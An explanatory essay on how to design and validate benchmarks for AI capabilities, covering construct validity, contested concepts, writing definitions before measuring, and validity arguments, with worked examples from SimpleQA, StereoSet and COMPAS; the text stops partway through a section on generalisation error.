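# Questions to ask when designing a benchmark for an AI capability

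## What a benchmark is and what its designer should ask

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. It consists of a set of questions, a format for the answers and a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and developers publish the results when they release a new model. The score is usually named after an ability broader than the test itself, such as "reasoning", "summarising" or "factuality". Nobody can observe these abilities directly, so the designer has to define "reasoning", for example, and then choose questions that require it, and a lot can go wrong at either step.

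In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) list questions for the people who make these decisions. The researchers work in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, but most of their questions apply to any test of an AI model. The list is easier to follow with a real benchmark as an example.

### From a task to a score

A task is the kind of problem a model must do, such as translating a sentence or answering questions about a text. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2021) describes a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, together with an informal description of what makes an output right. A benchmark is a set of test items (questions or problems) for a task, with a format and a scoring rule. The answer key holds the answers that the benchmark counts as correct. A capability is something a model can do, which people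 infer from its behaviour.

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a simple example of a benchmark. OpenAI wanted to measure whether language models get facts right. That is hard to do for ordinary answers, which may contain dozens of separate claims, so Wei, Nguyen and colleagues narrowed the task to short questions with a single, indisputable answer (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024).

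Human annotators then wrote the questions. One example is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer in the key is Michio Sugeno. The annotators had to specify the scope of each question ("which city" rather than "where") and avoid facts that might change. They also checked replies from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one model had got it wrong. The 4,326 questions in the finished set were therefore selected to be hard, so a score of 40% does not mean that a model knows 40% of facts in general.

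A second annotator answered every question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and the team dropped the questions on which the two disagreed. As a check, a third annotator answered 1,000 questions picked at random. After excluding mistakes by the grader and the third annotator, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous (for example, they didn't specify driving or flying distance), some had two right answers, and for others reputable sources contradicted each other.

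Scoring comes last. A language model compares each reply with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, while a reply that names Sugeno and a rival candidate counts as incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of 2024, got 28.9% of the items right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the remaining 35.0%. Of the items it attempted, then, it got 44.5% right. The headline score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the two success rates:

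2 × 28.9 × 44.5 / (28.9 + 44.5) = 35.0

GPT-4o, which hardly ever declined, got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, for an F-score of 38.4, which puts it ahead of Claude. But Wei and colleagues also describe a rule under which a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *p* points. With *p* at 1, GPT-4o scores −22.6 points per hundred items and Claude scores −7.2. Any penalty above about 0.38 puts Claude ahead, even though the items, replies and answer key are the same.

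### Two ways to reject the same benchmark

Conceptualisation means deciding what a task or capability is. Operationalisation means turning that conception into items, a format and a scoring rule. SimpleQA conceptualises factuality as the recall of short, settled facts, and operationalises it through instructions for annotators, a two-person check and an F-score.

A reader can object to what a benchmark measures without finding fault in how it was made. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones, so a reader who cares about long answers may feel that SimpleQA misses the point. Another reader may object that SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, such as the winner of a little-known engineering award, even if every answer in its key is correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of recall based on a different idea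 of which facts matter. It uses questions that many users had shown an interest in, and every answer had to be supported by Wikipedia.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), by contrast, accept SimpleQA's idea of testing short factual recall but reject much of its execution. In *SimpleQA Verified*, they report wrong answers in the key, a heavy tilt towards some topics and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Almost a third of all the answers were dates. Their revised version has 1,000 items, although some of the cuts had nothing to do with quality. They removed 809 items because the source pages' publishers had restricted AI companies' use of their sites.

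One step in that revision shows how much a scoring rule can matter. For numeric questions, the team replaced single figures in the key with acceptable ranges, so a model no longer had to give, for example, the longitude of Lilongwe to the last digit. On the same 1,073 items, the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4. Over the whole revision, its score rose only from 55.1 to 55.6. This small change isn't evidence that the original faults were harmless, because the team also favoured harder items at several stages, which would have lowered the score while the corrections raised it.

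The two kinds of objection need different fixes. The reader who wants long answers would still object if the annotators were more careful, and a better definition of factuality would not remove the Colombian municipalities. Subramonian and colleagues admit that the two kinds are often hard to tell apart, because it is hard to be certain that two people share a conception. For example, Haas and colleagues allowed only one item per source page, partly so that the items would represent topics users might ask about. That aim already partly matches the conception behind *The FACTS Leaderboard*.

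### Constructs, and concepts that stay in dispute

Social scientists, who faced this problem long before AI researchers did, use the word "construct" for an abstract property that people can measure only through its observable signs. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the idea by comparing height with socioeconomic status. If someone measures a person's height many times with an unbiased ruler, averaging the results cancels out the errors. Socioeconomic status can't be measured directly, so a researcher might use income as a stand-in. But income will understate the status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income, however many times the researcher measures it. Similarly, adding items to SimpleQA makes its score steadier from one run to the next but doesn't show whether recalling short answers is a good sign of factuality.

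Some constructs bring a further difficulty, because people agree that they matter but disagree about what they are. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called these "essentially contested concepts". In the paper of that name, Gallie (1956) imagined a sport something like skittles in which every team bowls in its own style, one for speed, another for direction, another for spin. The sport has no points or judges. The champions are those who play best, and each team's supporters insist that their side are the true champions and try to win the others over.

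Five conditions define a concept of this kind. People who apply it credit someone with a valued achievement (I). The achievement is complex (II), and people can describe its worth differently, depending on which part they put first (III). The concept is open, meaning that circumstances may change what counts as an instance in ways nobody can predict (IV). Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, has some grasp of their criteria, and maintains its own use against theirs (V).

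Gallie added two more conditions to distinguish such a concept from a confused one, where people use one word for two things and could stop arguing once somebody pointed this out. All sides must derive their use from an exemplar whose authority they accept (VI), and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved (VII). His real examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, and he conceded that none fits all seven conditions exactly. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, finds the same pattern in medical education, where committees argue over "competence" and "professionalism" and rarely agree.

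Subramonian and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any construct whose significance people generally understand but whose form they often disagree about. Their examples include "language understanding", "sentiment" and "commonsense knowledge". Gallie's stricter version still gives designers a useful test. If two people are arguing about factuality, and one means short recall while the other means accuracy in long answers, using two separate names will end most of the argument. Wei and colleagues did this by writing "short-form factuality" in their title. Disagreement over "language understanding" is harder to resolve. It is a term of praise for something complex, people rank its parts differently, and the competent human speaker serves as a rough exemplar. Condition VII looks doubtful, though, since it is far from obvious that rivalry between conceptions has brought anybody closer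 to understanding language.

When a construct is contested, Jacobs and Wallach prefer to state which understanding of it the measurement is meant to capture. They consider this more practical than requiring agreement on a single understanding before anyone measures anything, as they report some traditions in the social sciences do. Without such a statement, two teams may think they disagree about a formula when they actually disagree about values.

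### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the named construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and divide it into several aspects, four of which come up often in work on benchmarks.

Content validity is how well the items cover all the important parts of the construct and nothing else. A test of factual recall with no questions on medicine would have weaker content validity if the designer counts medicine as factual knowledge.

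Convergent validity is agreement between a test and other tests of the same construct. The other tests need to be sound, because two benchmarks with the same fault will also agree. SimpleQA and its revised version share most of their origins, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is valid.

A test has discriminant validity when it agrees less with tests of different constructs than with tests of the same construct. If a third of the answers are dates, a model that handles dates badly will lose marks for something other than poor recall. This is one reason Haas and colleagues rebalanced the answer types.

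Predictive validity is how well scores forecast results outside the test. For SimpleQA, a designer would ask whether models that score higher also make fewer false statements when they write a long biography.

Jacobs and Wallach also discuss face validity (whether the results look plausible), hypothesis validity (whether the results support what researchers already suspect about the construct) and consequential validity (what effects using the scores has, including on society).

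### The list of questions

The list by Subramonian and colleagues uses a few symbols, most with a subscript τ to show that they refer to the task. The right-hand column below applies the symbols to SimpleQA. Its entries are one reasonable reading, since Wei and colleagues never described SimpleQA in these terms.

| Symbol | Meaning | For SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| τ | the task | answering short factual questions |
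| B | the benchmark for that task | SimpleQA |
| C | the capabilities that the task involves | recalling facts; declining when unsure |
| y | the correct outputs | the answers in the key |
| M | acceptable methods of reaching them | recall of facts learned in training |
| ¬M | unacceptable methods | recall of the test items themselves |
| E | essentially contested constructs bound up with the task | "factuality", "knowing" |

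There are thirteen questions. Ten concern the conception of the task:

1. Which capabilities (C) do you believe the task involves, and why?
2. How do they differ from the capabilities that other benchmarks for the same task are meant to assess?
3. How might people contest your view of the correct outputs (y), the acceptable methods (M) and the unacceptable ones (¬M)?
4. How did you involve the relevant communities in making the benchmark?
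5. What would it accurately mean to "solve" the task?
6. Do you define the contested constructs (E) bound up with it?
7. How did you arrive at the names of the task and the benchmark?
8. Does the task's name avoid words that carry too many meanings or claim too much?
9. How might the benchmark confine "progress" to work on one conception of the task?
10. Do you leave room for other people to propose alternatives?

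The remaining three concern the measurement:

11. How well does the benchmark measure performance on the task as you conceive it?
12. Which kinds of validity may it lack, and why?
13. If a model did exceptionally well, what could the research community conclude?

The question about other benchmarks (2) matters because benchmarks with the same label can test different abilities. SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from Wikipedia, is also called a question answering benchmark. But it gives the model a passage that contains the answer, so the model needs to read and hardly needs to remember. SimpleQA supplies no passage. A claim that a model is "good at question answering" could rest on either benchmark, and what a reader should expect from the model would be quite different in each case.

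Methods (3) matter because a system can get the right answer through a shortcut, without the capability that the item was meant to require. SQuAD's question writers could see the answer as they wrote, and people in that position tend to reuse the words around it. *TyDi QA* (2020) cites earlier work in which simple word-matching programs did well on datasets made this way. Rajpurkar and colleagues had anticipated the problem, so they told SQuAD's question writers to use their own words and disabled copy-and-paste. These measures guard against one particular member of ¬M.

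On communities (4), the authors ask for more than consultation. They urge designers to put the perspectives of marginalised people first, rather than treat every side of a dispute as equal. A designer who does not share that commitment can still use the rest of the list.

SimpleQA shows why the list includes questions about names (7 and 8). "Short-form factuality" is a modest label, but Wei and colleagues also write that the benchmark tests whether models "know what they know". They put that phrase in quotation marks, though many philosophers would still want them to explain what "know" means here.

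An exceptional score (13) on SimpleQA would support a fairly narrow conclusion, that the model can supply short, settled facts of the sort that earlier models tended to miss. If about 3% of the items are faulty, a model that knew the truth should lose some marks on them, so a perfect score would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the answer key. The presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data is called contamination.

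Subramonian and colleagues want designers to answer the questions before, during and after construction, and to publish the answers with the benchmark, in the paper's section on limitations or future work. Asking early matters because a designer who first asks about contested outputs after annotation has ended can report a problem but can no longer do much about it.

The list is meant to supplement datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed as a way for the makers of a dataset to document details such as where the data came from and who collected it. A datasheet for SimpleQA could note that Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of its questions. It would not prompt anyone to ask whether short recall is the right idea of factuality, or to separate that question from the quality of the items. A survey of 46 practitioners supported the distinction between conception and measurement, but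 the paper acknowledges that the list had not been tried on an actual benchmark. Other researchers have since produced their own checklists and worksheets.

### What a benchmark has to deliver

How much the designer's answers matter depends on what one expects of a benchmark, and there are roughly four positions on this. Jacobs and Wallach, like Subramonian and colleagues, want the designer to define the capability first, or at least to say which understanding of it the items reflect. Others focus on the conclusions drawn from the scores. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) proposes a "validity argument", a set of criteria for checking whether a given interpretation of the scores holds up, so that each conclusion needs its own support.

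On a more modest view, a benchmark only has to rank systems. Schlangen quotes a dictionary of computer science that gives the typical purpose of a benchmark as comparing one system with others that have taken the same test. A score used this way need not represent any capability. The most sceptical view is that of Raji and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that no benchmark can measure progress towards general ability on tasks as vague as "language understanding". Their argument implies that designers should stop offering such benchmarks and test something narrower.

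## The case for defining a capability before testing it

Health care offers a clear argument for defining a construct before measuring it. Some US health programmes give extra help to patients with complex conditions and use predictive models to help choose them. The stated aim is to find the patients with the greatest care needs, but nobody can observe need directly, so many of the models predict each patient's future care costs instead. As Jacobs and Wallach explain, costs depend on a patient's access to care as well as their health. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health.

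A model could predict every patient's costs to the dollar and still select the wrong people, so better predictions would not have solved the problem. Writing down the aim did not prevent the mistake, but it made the mistake easier to find because researchers could compare the selections with the need the model was supposed to detect.

Many AI benchmarks don't clearly state what they aim to measure. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea, such as "reasoning", to a set of test items. They want designers to write a definition that other people can inspect before creating the items.

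### Four levels

Their framework has four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including what to observe and how to combine the observations. The measurement instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as annotation guidelines, a scoring rule or a piece of software. The measurements are the numbers it produces.

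The scheme is a variant of one that the political scientists Adcock and Collier proposed in *Measurement Validity* (2001) to separate disputes about concepts from problems of measurement. Systematisation means turning the background concept into an explicit definition. It is a demanding form of conceptualisation because the definition has to end in something observable.

Even mathematical reasoning, which looks like one of the easier capabilities to define, has several meanings. As a background concept, it covers solving word problems, proving theorems, finding errors in other people's proofs and judging which problems are worth working on. Wallach and colleagues note that education researchers dispute its meaning, and that philosophers and psychologists dispute the meaning of "reasoning" itself. Existing benchmarks also start from different ideas of it. The MATH paper refers to "problem-solving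 abilities", while the FrontierMath paper discusses what AI might contribute to mathematical research.

Suppose a designer's systematised concept of mathematical reasoning is reaching a correct answer through written steps, each of which follows from the problem, earlier steps or established results. This excludes lucky guesses and the choice of which problems to work on. The designer then needs indicators, which are variables that specify what to observe. Existing benchmarks offer at least three: whether the final answer is right, whether the steps are right, and how many steps are redundant.

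The designer also has to decide how the indicators combine, and this choice can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose two models each attempt 100 problems. Model A gets 90 answers right, but 30 of those solutions contain an invalid step. Model B gets 80 right, and 5 of those solutions contain an invalid step. Model A wins by 90 to 80 if only answers count, but Model B wins by 75 to 60 if the steps must also be valid. Whether to penalize redundant steps is harder to decide. A solution with unnecessary steps can still be correctly reasoned, so deducting marks for them partly measures efficiency.

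The designer hasn't yet written any items or code, and building the instrument requires more choices, starting with who or what will judge the steps. Mathematicians are expensive, while crowdworkers cost less but need more training. A language model can grade thousands of solutions, though it may accept the kinds of errors it would make itself. A proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs, is very reliable, but the tested model then has to write in a formal language, and its score will partly reflect how well it does that. Human judges also need guidelines that define a "step", because otherwise a model that skips routine algebra has fewer chances to go wrong.

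To take measurements, the designer has to apply the instrument to actual solutions, so they must choose a population of problems and a way to sample from it. Competition problems, university homework and the questions people send to a chatbot are different populations, and a score on one may not hold for another. Conversations are especially hard to sample because what a student types next depends on the system's last reply. A tester therefore cannot simply replay conversations that students had with a different system. Some researchers simulate the users instead, but Wallach and colleagues warn that these researchers then have to validate the simulation.

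### What a written definition makes possible

A written definition helps people interpret evidence about the scores. Wallach and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Razeghi and colleagues that a model's results on numerical problems correlate with how often the numbers in those problems appear in its training data. Under the definition above, this is a strong reason to doubt that the scores measure the capability, because a valid step stays valid whichever numbers it contains. The finding might not matter to someone who only wants to know how often a model gets everyday sums right, as long as the test used everyday numbers.

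Defining a capability first also makes disagreements between tests easier to interpret. If two tests use the same definition and give different results, at least one of them is faulty. If the definitions also differ, as they do for MATH and FrontierMath, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the definitions, the tests or both caused the difference.

Wallach and colleagues accept that the makers of mathematics benchmarks partly define the capability they test, but find that the definition is rarely complete and often mixed up with the choice of problems. The consequences are easier to see in tests of social bias. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping by language models. Both relied on crowdworkers who had only a general definition of a stereotype, so one worker might count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another might not.

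In 2021 Blodgett, who also co-wrote the Wallach and Subramonian papers, and colleagues listed the resulting faults. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) summarises their list, which includes swear words treated as stereotypes and items that name Ethiopia when the stereotype is about Africa in general. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a later check, in which two annotators reviewed 134 StereoSet sentences with these faults in mind. They labelled 8 as very stereotyping, 23 as somewhat stereotyping, 25 as some other form of harmful language and the remaining 78 (58%) as not stereotyping. These figures cover only the sentences reviewed, not all of StereoSet. The team considered StereoSet's general definition compatible with their own, which suggests that the problem was how much the definition left undecided.

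Even careful definitions can lead to different tests. The annotation guidelines for the FairPrism dataset rate a remark about a whole social group as "very" stereotyping and a similar remark about an individual as "somewhat" stereotyping. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, instead class one example as a harm to an individual and exclude it from the fairness-related harms they want to measure. Both teams wrote down where they drew the boundary, so readers can decide which they agree with.

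### Who gets to argue about the meaning

The framework's other main advantage is that it lets people outside machine learning dispute how a capability is defined. Every test reflects choices about what a word covers. If those choices appear only in scoring code and annotation guidelines, it is mostly people who build benchmarks who can challenge them. A written definition can be challenged by someone who doesn't know how the grader works. A teacher who reads the definition of mathematical reasoning above could object that it gives no credit for explaining a solution to a beginner, and a research mathematician could object that it ignores the choice of which problems to work on.

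Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, give the example of hate speech, which can be defined as speech that promotes violence or as speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A policymaker or a member of one of those groups may well have a view on which of these a company should measure, but it would be very hard to tell from a trained classifier which one the company had chosen.

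The timing of the consultation also matters. In the 2025 paper, Wallach and colleagues consider a team that measures demeaning text and asks the affected groups for comments only after finishing its definition. The groups might still catch an omission, such as the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", but they might also feel excluded because the team had already decided what counted as demeaning.

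Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, worked with community members on definitions for judging AI-generated images. They report that earlier researchers had consulted experts such as psychologists and linguists but had done little work on how to turn community members' experience into a definition. Outsiders can respond to a written definition, but someone still has to invite them to do so and act on what they say.

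### What practitioners thought in 2023

The argument so far assumes that people in the field understand the same task differently. Subramonian and colleagues looked for evidence of this in a 2023 survey of 46 people who worked on language technology. It covered eight tasks: sentiment analysis, natural language inference, question answering, summarisation, machine translation, named-entity recognition, coreference resolution and dependency parsing. For each task they knew, participants rated how well defined it was, from 1 (understanding of the objective varied from person to person) to 6 (the whole field understood the objective clearly and consistently).

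No task got a 6 from everyone. Ratings ranged from 2 to 6 for two tasks, natural language inference (deciding, for example, whether one sentence follows from another) and sentiment analysis (identifying the opinions or feelings in a text). Machine translation and coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same thing) seemed better defined.

Participants also rated the usual formats, datasets and metrics for each task. They tended to rate these higher for tasks they considered clearer, but the link was weak, especially for metrics. For example, they considered machine translation and summarisation fairly well defined but rated their metrics poorly. This fits the view that a clear definition helps but does not guarantee a good benchmark.

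The survey is weaker evidence than it may appear. Subramonian and colleagues asked people how consistent the field's understanding of a task was, because they considered it impractical to collect and compare each participant's definition. A spread from 2 to 6 therefore shows that practitioners disagreed about how consistent that understanding was. The results differed between tasks partly because the team deliberately picked tasks they expected to vary in clarity. That choice doesn't explain the spread within a single task, which is the more telling result.

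The paper acknowledges another possible explanation for the link between clarity and quality. The same people rated both, so someone who found a task confusing may have marked down its benchmarks too. The sample was also narrow. The team recruited through social media, mailing lists, groups for under-represented researchers and one technology company, and 32 of the 46 participants were academic researchers. English speakers, probably mostly from the United States, were over-represented, but the team collected no demographic data to show by how much. The paper offers more direct evidence by comparing benchmark papers, whose authors often name different capabilities for the same task.

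### Can AI write the definition?

Writing a good definition takes a lot of work. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do some of it. Several of the researchers, including Wallach, had also worked on the 2025 framework.

They first needed a standard format for a definition, which they call a concept specification. It consists of patterns with slots to fill. For hate-based rhetoric, one pattern is text that refers to a target group and conveys a hateful expression towards it. The target group slot can take values such as religion and disability, and the expression slot can take values such as slurs and comparisons with animals. Each pattern also comes with the theories behind it and definitions of its key terms.

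The team built two systems on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The direct system used a single prompt that explained the job, the format and the criteria for a good definition. The multi-agent system imitated how scholars might work. One agent reviewed the literature. A panel of simulated experts then proposed examples over several rounds while a moderator combined their suggestions, and two more agents took turns drafting and criticising the specification.

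Both systems defined two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. For comparison, the team converted an existing paper's account of each concept into the same format. One expert per concept then scored the results from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. Each expert spent about 15 hours scoring.

| | Hate-based rhetoric: multi-agent | Hate-based rhetoric: direct | Hate-based rhetoric: from existing paper | Digital empathy: multi-agent | Digital empathy: direct | Digital empathy: from existing paper |
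|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Readiness for measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The AI systems matched or beat the converted papers on everything except the clarity of the multi-agent definition of empathy. Agarwal and colleagues recognise that this is a low bar, because the original papers were not written for this format. Three of the four AI definitions got the lowest possible score for clarity, which is a serious failing because a definition is meant to make a concept clear.

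The main problem was inconsistency. One definition of a target group listed some protected characteristics that were missing from the values an annotator could choose, while migration status was among the values but not in the definition. Another entry defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. By contrast, one specification was too precise. It identified emotional support by searching for phrases such as "here for you", which is easy to apply but would miss most of the ways people comfort each other.

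The multi-agent system left a record of its research and discussions that people could check, while the direct system left none. The experts gave that record 4 out of 5 on both concepts for completeness and for relevance to users' needs. For how well they could trace the system's decisions, they gave it only 3 on one concept and 2 on the other.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested how much the definitions had in common. They labelled the same texts under two definitions and checked how well one set of labels predicted the other. For each label, the score is

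1 − (cross-entropy of the predictions / entropy of the label)

Entropy here is the uncertainty about whether a label applies to a text, and cross-entropy is roughly the uncertainty that remains after seeing the other definition's labels. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the other labels didn't help. The averages ranged from 0.345 to 0.505 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.124 to 0.317 for digital empathy. Part of the gap for empathy comes from format, since the converted paper used rating scales and the AI definitions used categories. But even the two AI definitions of empathy, which came from the same underlying model, predicted each other's labels poorly (0.277 and 0.317). Two teams could both say they were measuring empathy and record largely different things, which is a good reason to write the definitions down.

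The team did not test whether the AI-written definitions improved annotations or saved designers effort. They used only two concepts and two experts, both co-authors, although neither had helped to generate the definitions. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the realistic alternative to an AI-written definition is often no definition at all. That seems right, so a flawed draft is worth having if someone with time and knowledge corrects it.

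### Objections about need, relevance and cost

One objection that Wallach and colleagues heard from other researchers is that current evaluations have flaws but work well enough, and everybody uses them. They reply that "well enough" no longer suffices now that people use AI systems in so many real settings, and that researchers widely recognise the limitations. This reply only partly succeeds, because it does not show that better definitions would have changed any particular decision, and someone who only wants to rank two models may not need them. The reply is much stronger when a decision depends on what the score means, as when choosing patients for extra care.

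Other researchers say they already think about their assumptions or check their instruments against labelled data, but neither replaces a written definition. Readers can't use assumptions that the designer hasn't written down, and labelled data are only as good as the annotators' understanding of what they are labelling. StereoSet is an example of what can happen when each annotator has to supply that understanding themselves.

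A more basic objection is that evaluating AI isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues answer that AI systems do subjective, human tasks, so the concepts involve people and society. That answer works well for empathy and stereotyping but less well for mathematics, where a proof checker can settle whether a step is valid. But the argument for a definition requires only that nobody can observe the capability directly and that its name covers more than the test items do, whether or not the subject is social. Both conditions hold for mathematical reasoning, but they aren't a serious worry for a test that claims to measure only the addition of two-digit numbers.

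The strongest remaining objection is that defining a capability takes too much time and money. Wallach and colleagues reply that people who lack the time, money or desire to talk to social scientists can use the framework without doing so, though consulting them is probably wise when the stakes are high. They also say the process "shouldn't be a heavy lift" for people who already think about their assumptions. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper's description of systematisation as "cognitively demanding and resource-intensive", or with the 15 hours each expert spent just reviewing definitions of one concept. Jacobs and Wallach had also conceded that checking validity can take a lot of time. The best answer is to match the effort to the use. Wallach and colleagues ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, and by the same logic a small team comparing two summarisation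 tools could settle for a one-paragraph definition.

They agree that persuading the whole field to change would be a lot of work, but point out that separating a specification from its implementation has worked before in computing. The designers of IBM's System/360 distinguished the computer's logical structure from its physical construction. The comparison shows why the separation is attractive, since many instruments could share one definition. It is weaker evidence that the separation is feasible, because no test of whether an annotation guide captures empathy is as decisive as an engineer's test of whether a machine meets its specification.

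Designers seldom finish a definition before they start measuring. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) cites several studies in which practitioners needed repeated rounds to reconcile their idea of a criterion with the scores it gave to actual outputs. Wallach and colleagues accept this, and expect cost and feasibility to lead to revisions. "Define first" is therefore best understood as drafting a definition early and recording changes to it. Without that record, a team could quietly narrow the definition to whatever was easy to score.

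### Concepts with no agreed definition

Some concepts may have no agreed definition, and for fairness there is a mathematical reason why one score cannot satisfy everybody. US courts have used software called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that Black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend.

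A made-up example shows how both claims can be true. Two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A will reoffend but only 20 in group B. The software flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In group A it flags 40 reoffenders and 10 others. In group B it flags 16 reoffenders and 4 others. The 10 people wrongly flagged in group A are 20% of the 50 who will not reoffend, while the 4 in group B are only 5% of the 80 who will not. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and some flags are wrong, the software cannot equalise all of these percentages.

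More research on COMPAS would not settle which kind of equality matters most. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that this is a dispute about values, which the mathematics tends to hide from the people affected. They advise stating which understanding of a concept a measure reflects, so that measurement does not have to wait for agreement.

Testing only whether an instrument matches its stated definition leaves a loophole, because a designer can choose a definition that is trivially easy to match. Somebody could define mathematical reasoning as multiplying three-digit numbers and then measure it almost perfectly. Adcock and Collier treat objections to such a definition as a dispute about the concept, separate from the validity of the measurement. Wallach and colleagues also apply tests of validity to the definition, so a designer has to show that it reflects the most important parts of the background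 concept. That would rule out the multiplication test, but it would not settle disagreements about which parts are most important.

Definitions also depend on other words that people may dispute. One account of fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, but Jacobs and Wallach point out that "similar" is itself contested. This is less of a problem for mathematical reasoning, because mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step follows. People may not be able to reach similar agreement about empathy. The word may cover a loose family of behaviours, such as noticing distress, choosing kind words and giving useful help, with no single feature in common. A designer could still define and score each behaviour separately, but would have no good basis for adding those scores up into a single score for empathy.

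## Should a benchmark support conclusions or only rankings?

A careful definition helps a designer build a benchmark, but it doesn't settle what anyone can conclude from the scores. Suppose a model gets 90% on a set of mathematics problems. One reader concludes that it would get about 90% on new problems of the same kind, another that it can reason mathematically, and a third that a school could use it as a tutor. The claim about tutoring needs far more evidence than the claim about new problems.

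One approach is to judge validity separately for each conclusion, since a benchmark can support some claims and not others. Another is to draw fewer conclusions from the scores. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues that they are reliable only for ranking models, because the scores themselves rarely carry over from one dataset to another.

### Does validity belong to the test?

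Psychologists have long disagreed about what makes a test valid. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2004 that validity is a property of the test itself, and that a test is valid if differences in the construct it is meant to measure cause differences in the scores. On this view, SimpleQA is a valid test of factual recall if models score higher because they recall more facts. A company's later misuse of the scores would not affect the test's validity.

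Michael Kane, writing about educational tests in 2013, treated validity as a property of an interpretation or use of the scores, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who had already written in 1955 that it is naive to ask whether a test is valid, because people validate only the inferences they draw from it.

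Samuel Messick also counted the consequences of testing as part of validity. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. A high score might persuade an employer to replace staff with a system that is only good at multiple-choice questions.

An advantage of Borsboom's view is that it separates a factual question from what people do with the answer. It is hard to apply to AI, though, because nobody knows what inside a language model would count as "reasoning" or whether it causes the scores. Salaudeen and colleagues reject the view because it leaves out the decisions people base on tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka, in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025, revised 2026), see Borsboom's and Kane's views as compatible. Borsboom explains what it means for a test to be valid, and Kane explains how to justify a conclusion. This seems right, and a designer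 can act on Kane's advice without first settling what reasoning is.

Including consequences is more controversial, since a true statement doesn't become false when someone uses it badly. Freiesleben and Zezulka deal with this by treating the decision to act on a score as a separate inference with its own conditions, so a correct reading of a score doesn't justify every use of it.

### Four steps from a score to a conclusion

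Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's method to benchmarks. A researcher first states the inference they want to draw and its scope. They then list the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They may need to repeat these steps, because people tend to start with a claim that is too broad.

The logic fits in one line:

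M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measurements of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion they together imply. The measurements alone imply very little, so most of the effort goes into justifying the assumptions.

Long inferences usually break down into shorter ones that recur across benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five.

| Inference | What someone concludes | What has to hold |
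|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on new items of the same kind | The items are independent of the model, are a random sample, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up across related problems and data, and one metric is informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | The result describes performance on the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its categories, and the metric reflects success |
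| Predictability | The best score so far is close to the best possible | The models are varied, the dataset is large, and it includes the relevant information |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a particular way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

Each claim may apply to a model's error rate or only to its rank. Kane compared the steps in an argument to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can undermine the conclusion however strong the others are. It therefore makes sense to check the weakest step first.

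Generalisation is the most familiar of the five, and statistics gives it a precise form. A model's empirical error is its average error on the *n* items in the test:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its answer in the key and ℓ is the scoring rule, which in the simplest case gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error is the average over the whole population that the items came from:

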